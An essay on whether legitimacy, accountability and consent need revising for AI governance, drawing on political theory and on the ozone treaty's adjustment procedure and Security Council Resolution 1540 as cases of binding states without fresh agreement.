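# Legitimacy, Accountability and Consent in the Governance of Transformative Technology

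## What legitimacy, accountability and consent mean, and what it is to revise them

When people ask whether a government or other powerful body holds its power rightly, they most often appeal to legitimacy, accountability and consent. Legitimacy is the right to rule, or to make decisions that bind others. Someone who wields power is accountable when they must explain their conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Consent is agreement that makes something permissible or binding when it otherwise would not be. Political theorists and lawyers developed all three ideas mainly with states in mind, and later extended them to treaties and international organisations such as the United Nations.

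The steam engine and electricity remade whole economies over several generations, and nuclear weapons put much of humanity at risk within a few years of their invention. Inventions on this scale are called transformative technologies, and many governments and researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to be one. Such technologies raise the question of whether the older ideas of legitimacy, accountability and consent need revising. A laboratory can build something new in months, while a parliament may need years to pass a law and a treaty can take a decade to negotiate, and people in countries that had no say will live with the results. The ideas may be unable to cope with this, or they may be sound but the bodies that ought to apply them are slow or missing. The difference matters in practice because anyone who decides that consent is obsolete will stop asking for it.

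### Legitimacy

Legitimacy has two senses. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule. In the descriptive sense, which sociologists use, it is legitimate if people widely believe it has that right. A dictator can use propaganda to make people believe he has the right to rule when he does not. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) observe in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that when people disagree about whether the World Trade Organization (WTO) is legitimate, they normally disagree about whether it has the right to rule, which an opinion poll would not settle.

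The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union in *Governing in Europe* (1999), made a different distinction, between two grounds for calling a decision legitimate. Input legitimacy comes from how people take part in the decision, for example through elections. Output legitimacy comes from how well the decision serves them. An independent central bank has little input legitimacy and depends on output legitimacy. Joseph Raz's account of authority also leans towards output, since it holds that a directive binds people if following it helps them act on their own reasons better than judging for themselves would. But someone who claims the right to decide because the results will be good is asking people to accept that claim before they can see the results, and when nobody has yet measured a technology's effects, there is little to check the claim against.

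Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, wanted a test of legitimacy for bodies that make rules for states without being states themselves, such as the WTO, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council. They start from the purpose of judging legitimacy, which is to let people who disagree about justice support the common institutions they need. If each person supported only the institution they considered ideal, there would be no common institutions. The test must therefore require less than full justice. It must also require more than self-interest, since an institution can serve someone's interests without having any right to rule them. A legitimate institution gives people a content-independent reason to comply, meaning one that doesn't depend on what a particular rule says. For example, a club member who has agreed to the club's rules has a reason to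 follow even a rule that seems silly.

The traditional test for the legitimacy of international bodies is state consent, the principle that international rules bind a state only if it has accepted them. Buchanan and Keohane reject this test because many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, and a government that lacks legitimacy cannot confer it on an international body. A defender might answer that requiring consent at least protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that it would also give every tyranny a veto, allowing it to act as a holdout, a party whose refusal can defeat an arrangement that nearly all others accept. They add that weak states are the majority in most multilateral bodies and have more to fear from what powerful states do outside those bodies than inside them.

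Counting only the consent of democracies helps, but it is not enough. A small democracy can hardly stay out of the WTO, so its agreement is not very voluntary. Voters at home have little influence over how officials in Geneva or Washington use their discretion. An agreement among democracies, which tend to be rich, also leaves out people who live elsewhere. Buchanan and Keohane therefore treat the continuing consent of rights-respecting democracies as a strong presumption of legitimacy, not a guarantee. Not every such state has to consent, because a democracy waging an unjust war cannot strip legitimacy from a body that exists to restrain unjust wars.

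They stop short of demanding global democracy because, they argue, the conditions for it do not exist. The world has no political structure through which everyone could exercise equal control, and no public that sees itself as one community and debates its common affairs. A federation of existing states would include many undemocratic members. Democracy worth having also needs a free press and working checks on officials, which elections alone do not provide.

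Their alternative, the Complex Standard, keeps the presumption of democratic consent and adds three substantive tests. The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. It must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver much better. It must not depart grossly from its own rules and stated aims. They illustrate failure of the third test with the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his cronies, and the most damning charge was that the UN's own overseers did not follow its accountability procedures. The tests are matters of degree, and an institution that fails one may still count as legitimate if the alternative is bad enough.

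Outsiders can seldom see enough of an institution to apply such tests, so the standard also requires the institution to justify its policies publicly, answer requests for evidence, and let critics dispute even the terms of its accountability. Buchanan and Keohane borrow an analogy from economics, in which a buyer may fairly suspect a used car if the seller refuses to let a mechanic examine it.

This is the most careful proposal available for bodies above the state, though it is meant only "for the time being" and is expected to be revised. It has two weaknesses for governing fast-moving technology. The checking takes time, since journalists, campaigners and legislatures have to gather information, put it together and press for change. The proposal also assumes an organisation that states created and can leave, which a private company is not. Lefkowitz (2016) sets a lower standard in *Democracy,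 Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, arguing that international law can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds alone, even where it is neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement. That would make quick action easier to defend, but it would also make legitimacy depend almost entirely on output, with the difficulty of giving credit in advance.

### Accountability

Almost everyone favours accountability, which is partly why the word is used so loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that it had become a catch-all for good intentions, and proposed a narrow definition. An actor, such as a minister, has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

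Some scholars would count reporting and debate as accountability even without possible consequences. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a penalty distinguishes being answerable from merely providing information. The penalty does not have to be imposed, and it can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot punish anyone but can expose a failure that parliament then takes up with the minister.

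The definition excludes transparency and public consultation, which are often mistaken for accountability. A company that publishes a long safety document is being transparent, but publication does not make it accountable unless a particular body must read the document, ask about it and act on it. Public consultation comes before a decision, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Grant and Keohane (2005) draw the same boundary in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*. They treat the US president's veto, which stops a law in advance, as part of the system of checks and balances, and impeachment as accountability.

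This leaves open who has the right to be the forum. Grant and Keohane find two answers in the history of democratic thought. In the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power, while in the participation model they answer to those affected by their decisions. Elections within a democracy provide both kinds of accountability, because the voters who choose a government are mostly the people who live under its laws.

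The two models lead to opposite conclusions about the World Bank. Governments created the Bank and fund it, the major financial powers control its executive board, and senior officials who badly antagonise the United States lose their posts. By the standard of delegation, accountability is working as it should. But the Bank's loans affect poor people who had no part in these arrangements, and the campaigning groups that speak for them call the Bank unaccountable. The Bank's staff think that they themselves answer to governments, while the campaigners answer to nobody. Demanding "more accountability" from both sides would not help resolve this dispute. Buchanan and Keohane add that being highly accountable to its largest donors may help preserve what is wrong with the Bank.

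Each model is incomplete at the global level. If being affected were enough to earn a say, everyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states, and everyone who pays interest could claim one at the US Federal Reserve. A country settles who gets a say by having a defined body of citizens, but the world has no equivalent. The delegation model overlooks power that nobody delegated. The world's population never authorised multinational firms, campaigning groups or states. When activists attacked the sportswear company Nike in the late 1990s over sweatshops run by its contractors, they put pressure on it through its reputation. Nike had not necessarily broken any law, and no one had given it a mandate to betray. Grant and Keohane count reputation as a real accountability mechanism, alongside courts, markets, budgets and the power to dismiss, but it is diffuse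 and has little effect on a firm whose customers do not mind.

### Consent

A surgeon who cuts a patient open commits an assault unless the patient has agreed. Political consent is supposed to work the same way, turning what would be mere force into something people have allowed.

Consent is valid only if the person knows what they are agreeing to, agrees freely, and could have refused. *Consent*, an encyclopaedia entry by the American philosopher A. John Simmons (1998), excludes agreement obtained through coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. It also limits what a person can consent to: in most legal systems, courts will not enforce an agreement to become a slave or to let oneself be killed.

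Consent is explicit when a person signs, swears or says yes. It is tacit when others infer it from conduct or silence. The idea of tacit consent is at least as old as Plato's *Crito*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* recounts how Socrates, in that dialogue, treats his long residence in Athens as an agreement to obey its laws. John Locke later argued that anyone who enjoys a government's territory tacitly consents to it while they remain. Hypothetical consent is what reasonable people would accept under fair conditions, and it requires no actual agreement. In John Rawls's version, the best known, people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will occupy in it.

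Simmons accepts that silence can be real consent in the right setting. In his example, which T. R. Edward retells, a chairman tells the board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. The members agree by staying silent. Their silence counts as consent because they had a chance to object and objecting was easy. It would not have counted if the chairman had required objectors to cut off an arm.

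Ordinary citizenship seems to fall short of this standard. The essay *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* lays out Simmons's 1976 argument. A consent theory has to explain why most citizens, in normal circumstances, have duties to their state, and it can do so only if most of them have consented, explicitly or tacitly. Few have consented explicitly, and few have consented tacitly, because nobody ever asked them in a setting where silence would be an answer. Simmons therefore concludes that the theory fails. David Hume had made a similar point in 1748, comparing a citizen who "consents" by staying in the country to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

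Many theorists responded by looking for other foundations for political obligation. Simmons (2019), in *Obligation, political*, lists the benefits citizens receive from government, their roles in a community, and the moral quality of the institutions. Sceptics conclude that most citizens, even of decent states, have no political obligations. One could also conclude, more modestly, that the idea of consent is still sound but states have rarely met its conditions, and that this was true long before computers existed.

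State consent does not have to meet several of the conditions for personal consent. When a government ratifies a treaty, it commits millions of people who may have opposed it, along with future governments and citizens not yet born. State consent also requires less freedom. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) voids a treaty that one side obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force, but it contains no comparable rule against hard economic bargaining. International lawyers also disagree about how much international law still rests on state consent. The small democracy that cannot afford to stay out of the WTO has consented in the legal sense, but may not have consented by Simmons's criteria.

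Since coerced consent is void, some philosophers question whether a wrongful refusal should always be valid. On this view, someone who had a duty to consent but refused may be in the same position as if they had agreed. The idea is attractive when a single holdout government blocks a measure that would protect everyone, but it is dangerous because the party that wants to proceed will usually be the one that judges the refusal wrongful.

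### Three levels of revision

The claim that technology forces people to revise these ideas could mean three things. They might change the concept (what the word means), the standard (what counts as satisfying it), or the institution that carries it out.

The history of voting shows the difference between changing a standard, an institution and a concept. In Britain around 1800, government by consent meant in practice the consent of a small minority of men with property. Over the next century and more, reformers won the vote for working men and then for women. This changed the standard by widening who counted as "the people", but it did not change what consent means. The suffragists could argue so effectively because they held the country to an idea it already professed. The secret ballot, which Britain adopted in 1872, changed the institution. It better protected the free choice that consent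 already required, because landlords could no longer watch their tenants vote. If a government cancelled an election because a statistical model could predict the result almost perfectly, and announced that the voters had consented, it would be changing the concept, since nobody would have agreed to anything.

Philosophers call the deliberate reworking of concepts conceptual engineering. Jeroen Hopster and Guido Löhr, in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* (2023), apply it to cases in which an invention upsets existing concepts. A technology may produce something that no existing concept fits, or something to which two concepts seem to apply at once, as when people ask whether an AI system is an agent or an object. They argue that the aim in such cases is usually to adapt a concept so that it keeps its old function, and less often to improve it. The mechanical ventilator,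 a familiar example, upset the concept of death by keeping hearts and lungs going in patients whose brains had irreversibly stopped. Doctors and legislators had to decide whether those patients were dead.

The doctors arguably changed only the test for death and not its meaning, which shows that the line between a concept and its standards can blur. Accountability is another unclear case. Bovens, following the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, traces it to 1085, when William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed, which his agents entered in the Domesday Books. Over the following centuries the relation reversed, and the word now describes citizens auditing their rulers. Somebody still gives an account to somebody who can act on it, but the reversal seems closer to a new concept than to a new test. Buchanan and Keohane, by contrast, clearly revise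 only the standards. They keep legitimacy as the right to rule and change the conditions for having it.

### Whether technology forces the issue

The most obvious pressure is speed. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI governance risks being permanently one step behind the technology. Another pressure is that AI's effects cross borders. A country that regulates lightly may gain an advantage while others bear part of the harm, which tempts every country to regulate less. Governments have recognised this problem. In an inventory kept by the Council of Europe, international organisations account for 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, and national authorities for 154. However, most of these initiatives were not binding law, and no central institution oversaw them.

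Irreversibility is a deeper problem because it affects how the concepts themselves work. Accountability comes after the fact. It deters misconduct only if the actor expects that a forum will exist afterwards, that its penalties will still matter, and that some of the damage can still be repaired. Consent often includes a right to withdraw; Locke's tacit consenter, for example, could leave. When a decision cannot be undone, people can refuse only beforehand, and a forum that meets afterwards can do little except record what happened.

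A few private companies develop the most capable AI, and they operate across many jurisdictions. Nobody delegated to them the power this gives them, so under the delegation model they should answer only to their shareholders and the states where they do business. The participation model would make them answerable to nearly everyone alive, but it offers no way to bring those people together.

These pressures are real, but not all of them show that the concepts need revising. Tallberg and colleagues report disagreement over whether AI's challenges are new. Those who think so stress that AI systems make decisions with some autonomy and by methods that are hard to inspect. Others compare AI with the steam engine and electricity, or look for lessons in the control of nuclear weapons. Two scandals that Tallberg and colleagues describe support the second view, at least for governments' use of AI.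 In Australia, the government had to rescind 400,000 false demands issued by "Robodebt", an automated system for detecting mistaken welfare payments. In the Netherlands, an algorithm generated wrongful demands that families repay child benefits, which pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty, and the government resigned. Both cases had an actor, a forum and a consequence, as Bovens describes. The forums acted only after great harm, which is a problem with the institutions rather than the concept of accountability.

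The opposite conclusion also deserves some distrust. Critics use the phrase "AI exceptionalism" for the habit of treating AI as so unlike everything before it that ordinary rules cannot apply. The habit suits anyone who wants to escape those rules. If product liability, competition law and the duty to answer a parliament's questions are all obsolete, a company may carry on without them while philosophers look for replacements. This criticism does not show that exceptionalism is wrong, since a claim can be both convenient and true, but it is a reason to put the burden of proof on those who want new concepts. Someone who wants a new concept of consent should first show that asking people, under the old one, is impossible and not just slow or unwelcome.

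### Five social contract theories applied to AI

*AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to assess how well the inherited ideas apply to AI. It takes five theories that ground political authority in some form of agreement, identifies what each requires for legitimacy and consent, and compares those requirements with how AI now operates, chiefly in public administration. The comparison is conceptual and does not include a survey of citizens or an in-depth study of a particular system.

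Each of the five theories gives different grounds for criticising automated decision-making. Thomas Hobbes's theory is the least demanding, since subjects authorise a sovereign once and it keeps its authority as long as it keeps the peace. A Hobbesian government could defend predictive policing because crime fell, even if the software singled out certain neighbourhoods. But Hobbes also requires a clear holder of power, and with opaque systems it is often unclear who decided. Locke's theory depends on the possibility of leaving, which means little to someone who cannot file taxes or claim benefits without using an automated system. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wanted citizens to write the laws they obey, but few citizens have any say in the rules that engineers put into code. Rawls's imagined choosers would hardly accept a health service that rationed care using biased data, but in real life most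 people lack the access and expertise to discover the bias. Robert Nozick, a libertarian, rejects hypothetical consent outright, arguing that nobody may impose something on people just because they would agree to it in imaginary conditions. Under his theory, the test is whether individual rights have been violated, so it is hard to object to a firm that violates none but still controls access to jobs and credit.

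Chung and Schiff conclude that the deficits are structural and that none of the theories can address them alone. They add that all five were designed for bounded states and don't account for private authority that crosses borders or for decisions that nobody can explain. They propose combining the theories. They take from Hobbes the rule that every AI system in public governance must have a named authority that is legally responsible for it, and from Locke the power to reverse decisions that affect rights. Rousseau contributes public participation, for instance through citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people chosen by lot hear evidence and deliberate. Rawls contributes tests for unfair outcomes, and Nozick contributes the demand that people keep a practical alternative to dealing with the AI system.

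AI probably accounts for less of this gap than the paper suggests. Locke's right of exit was already useless to Hume's man on the ship, and Rousseau's co-authorship was already impossible in any large state with a civil service. AI makes these failures worse and adds a new problem when nobody can reconstruct a decision. But most of the hybrid consists of changes to institutions: a named official, an audit, and a way to appeal. A government could adopt these now without changing Hobbes's and Locke's vocabulary.

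Two of their proposals go further. The first is to measure legitimacy continuously by surveying affected communities on whether they find a system fair. The surveys would be useful for measuring legitimacy in the descriptive sense, but a system can be popular and still have no right to decide, and their term "subjective legitimacy" blurs this distinction. The second is to replace explicit consent with robust procedural safeguards where opting out is not feasible, such as a period in which citizens can review and challenge a new tax algorithm before it takes effect. This is a good safeguard, but it is not consent, because citizens whose objections can be overruled have been heard but have not been able to refuse.

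## Binding states without fresh agreement: the ozone treaty and Security Council Resolution 1540

States, like citizens, sometimes have to obey a rule they had no chance to refuse, though international law normally avoids this. Governments negotiate and sign a treaty, and each state then ratifies it, in many countries only after parliament has voted. The treaty does not bind a state that has not ratified it, and later changes usually have to go through the same steps. This can take years, by which time the problem may have changed.

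Meyer (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, notes that international bodies can rarely make decisions that formally bind dissenting members. The well-known exceptions he gives are technical adjustments to the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and orders of the UN Security Council under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. Both bypass ratification and are much faster, but the states they bind had agreed to very different things beforehand.

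### How the ozone treaty tightens itself

The ozone layer screens the earth from ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy it. In September 1987 governments agreed on the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, under which each party would cut its consumption of the main CFCs to half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. The science was still developing, and the negotiators expected to revise these figures.

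They made the 50 per cent cut the default so that it would be harder to reverse. It would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. To stop the cut, a reluctant state would have had to assemble a large coalition, because refusing its own agreement was not enough.

Article 2(9) of the protocol lets the parties tighten limits through a procedure called adjustment. Expert panels first review the science, technology and economics, which they do at least every four years. The treaty's secretariat must send any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus, but as a last resort they may decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, then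 notifies every party, and the adjustment comes into force six months later. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* reproduces the rule that such decisions "shall be binding on all Parties". They bind even parties that voted against them, and they don't require ratification.

In 1987, an adjustment needed a two-thirds majority, and the states in that majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. This gave the United States and Europe a great deal of weight. A 1990 amendment, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), kept the two-thirds rule but replaced the consumption condition. An adjustment now also needs a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting, so either group can block it.

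Amendments are slower than adjustments. An adjustment can change the amounts and dates for substances already on the treaty's lists, but adding a new substance takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties used both procedures at their London meeting in June 1990. They used an adjustment to replace the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. They adopted the adjustment on 29 June 1990, and it came into force on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). They also adopted an amendment that added further chemicals to the treaty, but it did not come into force until August 1992.

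The parties used both procedures to control hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry had adopted as a less harmful substitute for CFCs. A 1992 amendment brought HCFCs under the treaty, and adjustments then tightened the limits. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* made a small change, replacing "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula for the cap on consumption. In September 2007 the parties agreed a much larger adjustment, which came into force in May 2008. It brought the phase-out forward by ten years, to 2020 for developed countries and 2030 for developing ones, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment.

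The parties seem to have adopted every adjustment by consensus and never used the majority vote. The voting rule still matters, because a government that knows it can be outvoted will bargain for more time or money instead of trying to block the measure. Developing countries got both, with later deadlines under the treaty and, from 1990, a fund paid for by richer states to help them meet the cost. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a government joined the consensus because others persuaded it or because it expected to lose a vote.

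The protocol also meets Bovens's definition of accountability. Each party reports its figures every year, a committee of ten parties examines them, and the meeting of all parties can offer help, issue a caution or suspend a state's privileges under the treaty. The results have been good, and the United Nations (2018) described the ozone layer as healing and likely to recover by around mid-century.

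### Resolution 1540

The Security Council has fifteen members. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States are permanent members and can veto any substantive decision, while the other ten serve two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. For decades, those decisions mostly concerned a particular war or government. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to act against the financing of terrorism. The resolution had no end date and did not single out any country.

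In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council to do something similar about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Treaties already restricted what states could do with such weapons, but barely covered terrorists and smugglers. The best evidence of this gap came from Pakistan. RFE/RL reported at the time that the father of the country's nuclear programme had been involved in a network that sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya.

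The permanent members discussed an American draft among themselves for months before showing it to the elected members or the public, according to *Security Council Resolution 1540*, a timeline by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The Council adopted the final text on 28 April 2004, seven months after Bush's speech. The Arms Control Association's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD* explains that the resolution obliges every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate, effective" laws against non-state actors acquiring these weapons, including export and border controls. Only 15 of the UN's 191 members sat on the Council, so the other 176 had to change or review their laws because of a decision on which they had no vote.

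The states that would be bound did have a hearing. Six states outside the Security Council's permanent membership, among them Canada, Mexico and South Africa, had asked for an open debate. The Council held it at its *4950th meeting* (2004), six days before the vote, where the ambassador of the Philippines said, "Those who are bound should be heard." More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak, and the president asked each to keep to four minutes.

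Hardly anyone at the debate disputed the aim, but states disagreed over whether the Council had the right to pursue it in this way. Algeria's ambassador said that the Charter plainly gave the Council no mandate to legislate for the international community. He accepted the draft as an exceptional response to an urgent danger, but wanted states to negotiate a proper treaty alongside it. Brazil asked for wording that respected the independence of national congresses, since the Council cannot easily tell an elected legislature how to vote. The ambassador of Spain, one of the sponsors, openly acknowledged that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community" and said it should therefore preferably, "although not necessarily", act by consensus and after consulting non-members.

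Pakistan raised the most objections. It doubted that the Council could prescribe laws to member states, and it objected to obligations that those states' governments and legislatures had not freely accepted. It also denied that the threat was imminent enough for Chapter VII, and feared that invoking Chapter VII might later be used to justify force. It considered the proposed monitoring committee unnecessary and expected it to harass countries that, like Pakistan, had stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It found key terms, such as "related materials", unclear. Finally, it thought that five states with both nuclear weapons and a veto should not oversee everyone else's compliance. The veto had troubled reformers since 1946, when the American Baruch Plan proposed that no state be able to veto punishment for atomic violations.

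Britain's ambassador answered that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority, and that the measure should not have to wait for a treaty that might take years or never come. Chile pointed out that states had already used the consensus rule to obstruct two agreements, one to verify the ban on biological weapons and one to end the production of fissile material for bombs. Experience supports Britain's concern about delay. A treaty against nuclear terrorism, which partly overlaps with the resolution, was under negotiation from 1998 to 2005 and did not come into force until 2007.

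The sponsors revised the text three times. At China's request, they dropped a reference to interdiction, which means stopping suspect shipments. After the vote, at the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), Pakistan's ambassador said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" and listed the other changes. The word "henceforth" now ruled out any retroactive effect, and references to duties under existing treaties applied only to states that had joined them. The text left states to choose their own legislation and limited the committee to two years. It still invoked Chapter VII. Pakistan, which Dawn's *UN asks states to restrict WMDs* (2004) described as the last holdout, voted in favour, and the resolution passed by fifteen votes to none.

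Pakistan could not have blocked the resolution, which needed nine votes and no veto. It had influence because the sponsors wanted unanimity and it happened to hold a Council seat that year. India, which like Pakistan had nuclear weapons and had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had no seat. It spoke in the debate, and the day before the vote it called the draft a further step in a process that India had begun in the General Assembly (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, 2004).

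The Council repeatedly extended the committee's original two-year mandate. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* records the first renewal, for two more years, in April 2006. The Council then extended the mandate by three years in 2008, by ten in 2011, and in 2022 until November 2032. Pakistan had hoped that new treaties would soon relieve the Council of its "exceptional responsibilities", but the measure became a standing part of the system. Each renewal, like the original resolution, depended on the votes of fifteen states.

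Compliance with Resolution 1540 has been mixed. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) observed that resolutions of this kind make law much more quickly than treaties do, but that this one's effect would depend largely on whether the committee and supporting states could get it implemented worldwide. Many states missed the six-month deadline for their first report. Nearly all have since reported, but filing a report is much easier than passing an export-control law and training customs officers to enforce it, and many countries still have gaps in their controls.

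Accountability under the resolution runs mostly from states to the Council. States explain themselves to the Council's committee, and the Council can return to the matter if it is dissatisfied. No comparable forum can question and penalise the Council. The General Assembly elects the ten non-permanent members, but the Charter bars them from serving two terms in a row, so the Assembly cannot penalise them by refusing to re-elect them. It has no say over the five permanent members. No court has a general power to strike down a resolution. The open debate improved the text, but it took place before the decision, so by Bovens's definition it was consultation rather than accountability.

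### The case against requiring consent

Some international lawyers think such cases are too rare. In *Against Consent* (2012), Guzman argues that the commitment to state consent makes the world's largest problems nearly impossible to solve, because any state can avoid a change it dislikes by withholding agreement. Only changes that benefit every affected state can then pass.

Guzman puts the point in economists' terms. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if nobody compensates the losers. Suppose a factory state pollutes a river. Cleaning it up would cost that state 10 and benefit its neighbour downstream by 15. The clean-up is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement worth 5, but the factory state will refuse because it would bear the cost and gain nothing. If the neighbour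 pays it 12, both come out ahead and consent is possible. The ozone fund worked roughly like that payment. Guzman worries that such deals become harder to construct as the number of parties grows. Twenty-three states negotiated the original postwar trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Its successor, the WTO, began with 128 members and had 153 when he wrote, and its latest round of talks had run since 2001 without agreement.

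Guzman takes the reasons for requiring consent seriously. One is that states are more likely to obey rules they have accepted. He replies that states often break those rules too, and that a rule can be worth having even if it is sometimes broken. Soldiers commit war crimes in nearly every war, for example, but the ban is still worthwhile if it prevents some of them. Another reason is that consent makes rules legitimate. He replies that no one would call a national parliament more legitimate if every law needed a unanimous vote, since that would give small minorities too much power. He gives the most attention to a third reason, that unanimous agreement is the best available evidence that a rule does more good than harm. He accepts this, but thinks that requiring unanimity prevents too many improvements.

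The parliamentary comparison is weaker than it looks, because a citizen who loses one vote may win the next, and belongs to a community with courts, a constitution and a shared press. Buchanan and Keohane denied that the world has anything equivalent. The Kaldor-Hicks test also requires someone to add up the gains and losses, and if no one compensates the losers, a change can pass the test even though a poor country bears all the losses and the benefits go elsewhere. Guzman himself notes that developing countries may have accepted stricter patent and copyright rules in the 1990s only because the alternative was exclusion from the new trading system. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that the rules were good for them.

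He wants states to give more weight to soft law, meaning formally non-binding norms produced by international organisations and tribunals. This is a milder remedy than his title suggests, and he does not ask for a world legislature. Laurence Helfer had made a related case in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2008), where he called the need for consent a "bedrock understanding" of the international legal system and argued that voluntary treaty-making often produces a "problematic result".

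### When one refusal matters

A calculation shows the force of Guzman's complaint. Suppose that each of the UN's 193 members will accept a proposed treaty with probability 0.98, independently of the others. On average only about four states would refuse, but the probability that all accept is 0.98^193, or about 0.02. For an even chance of unanimity, each state would have to accept with probability above 0.996. With only the 23 states of the first trade agreement, the same 0.98 gives a 0.63 probability of unanimity. Under a two-thirds rule with all 193 states voting, the proposal would be practically certain to pass.

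The calculation wrongly assumes that governments decide independently. Allies follow one another, which makes unanimity more likely than the calculation suggests, but a government that knows its agreement is indispensable may hold out for concessions, which makes unanimity less likely. The ozone treaty had about 190 parties in 2007, and they still reached consensus on the HCFC phase-out, after years of bargaining and with funding on offer. The figure of 0.02 therefore illustrates how much diplomacy is needed when everyone must agree, and is not a forecast.

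Whether that work is necessary depends on the problem. Preventing the smuggling of weapons materials is close to a weakest-link problem, in which the result depends on the worst performer. If 192 states guard their pathogens and enriched uranium and one does not, smugglers will go to that one. A treaty among willing states would leave out the states that matter most. This is the best argument for Resolution 1540, and it would apply equally well to any technology that a single careless country could release on everyone else.

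Most problems can be managed without every state taking part. When the result depends on the total of everyone's efforts, a treaty can achieve most of its aim without the last few states. The ozone protocol needed only eleven ratifications to come into force, provided that those states accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances. A small country that used few CFCs could have stayed out without doing much damage, though a large producer could not. The protocol also discouraged states from staying out by restricting trade with them in those substances. And where cooperation mainly benefits those who take part, as with international mail, a state that refuses harms itself more than anyone else.

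Even a treaty that binds only the states that accept it can give holdouts power if they help negotiate its text. Meyer's example is the 2010 meeting in Kampala that added the crime of aggression to the statute of the International Criminal Court. Adoption in practice required consensus among the participating states, so some that probably never meant to ratify the change were able to weaken it for those that did. In an ordinary negotiation the others could have gone ahead without them, but members of a standing institution cannot easily do this. Meyer thinks they accept this drawback because states compromise more readily when they are guaranteed a seat in future negotiations.

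### What happens when states go round consent

*The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014) found that formal international law had kept most of its consensual character in the fields of competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. This is evidence against a general shift from consent to majority voting, which the calculation might suggest. Governance outside formal law had grown, especially informal rule-making by small groups and unilateral action by powerful states, where consent counts for less and hierarchy is often pronounced.

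In competition law, for instance, attempts to negotiate a global agreement have failed. Since a 1945 ruling against the Aluminum Company of America, however, American courts have applied American law to foreign cartels that affect the American market, and Europe has developed similar doctrines. In terrorist financing, a group of mostly wealthy governments called the Financial Action Task Force writes legally non-binding recommendations and publishes lists of countries that fall short of them. Because being listed can drive banks away, states that never joined the group generally comply. Soft law of this kind complicates Guzman's proposal, because those who follow it seldom choose those who write it.

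Krisch has some sympathy for the argument against consent, but thinks it leaves out the question of which decisions ought to be international. An earlier draft, *From Consent to Consultation* (Krisch, 2013), finds that representation and consultation partly make up for the loss of consent. The four-minute speeches on Resolution 1540 would be an example. Tom Ginsburg's *From Contract to Status* (2014) connects the trend to the nineteenth-century scholar Henry Maine's idea that legal systems move from status, where rights depend on who a person is, to contract, where they depend on agreement. Ginsburg's title reverses the order. In his account, status and power had never left international law, and the formal equality of states had only hidden them.

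Benvenisti and Downs took this further in their *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"* (2014), doubting that consent ever restrained powerful states much. They cite the lawyer Joseph Weiler, who likened most states' consent to that of a computer user who clicks "I Agree" on Microsoft's terms because doing without the software is not a real option. If that is right, the decay of consent may even help weak states. Once a powerful state can no longer claim that everyone agreed, others can press it to give reasons and let them take part. Benvenisti and Downs call Krisch's claim that most states have less influence in the new arrangements unsubstantiated, and they expect the pattern to change again as power shifts.

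Formal consent often conceals pressure, but weak states still lose something when it is no longer required. A state under pressure to sign can at least bargain over the text and can sometimes stay out, while a country on a list it had no part in drawing up can do neither. It is useful that powerful states now have to give reasons, but in 2004 they gave them over a few weeks, after months of talks among themselves.

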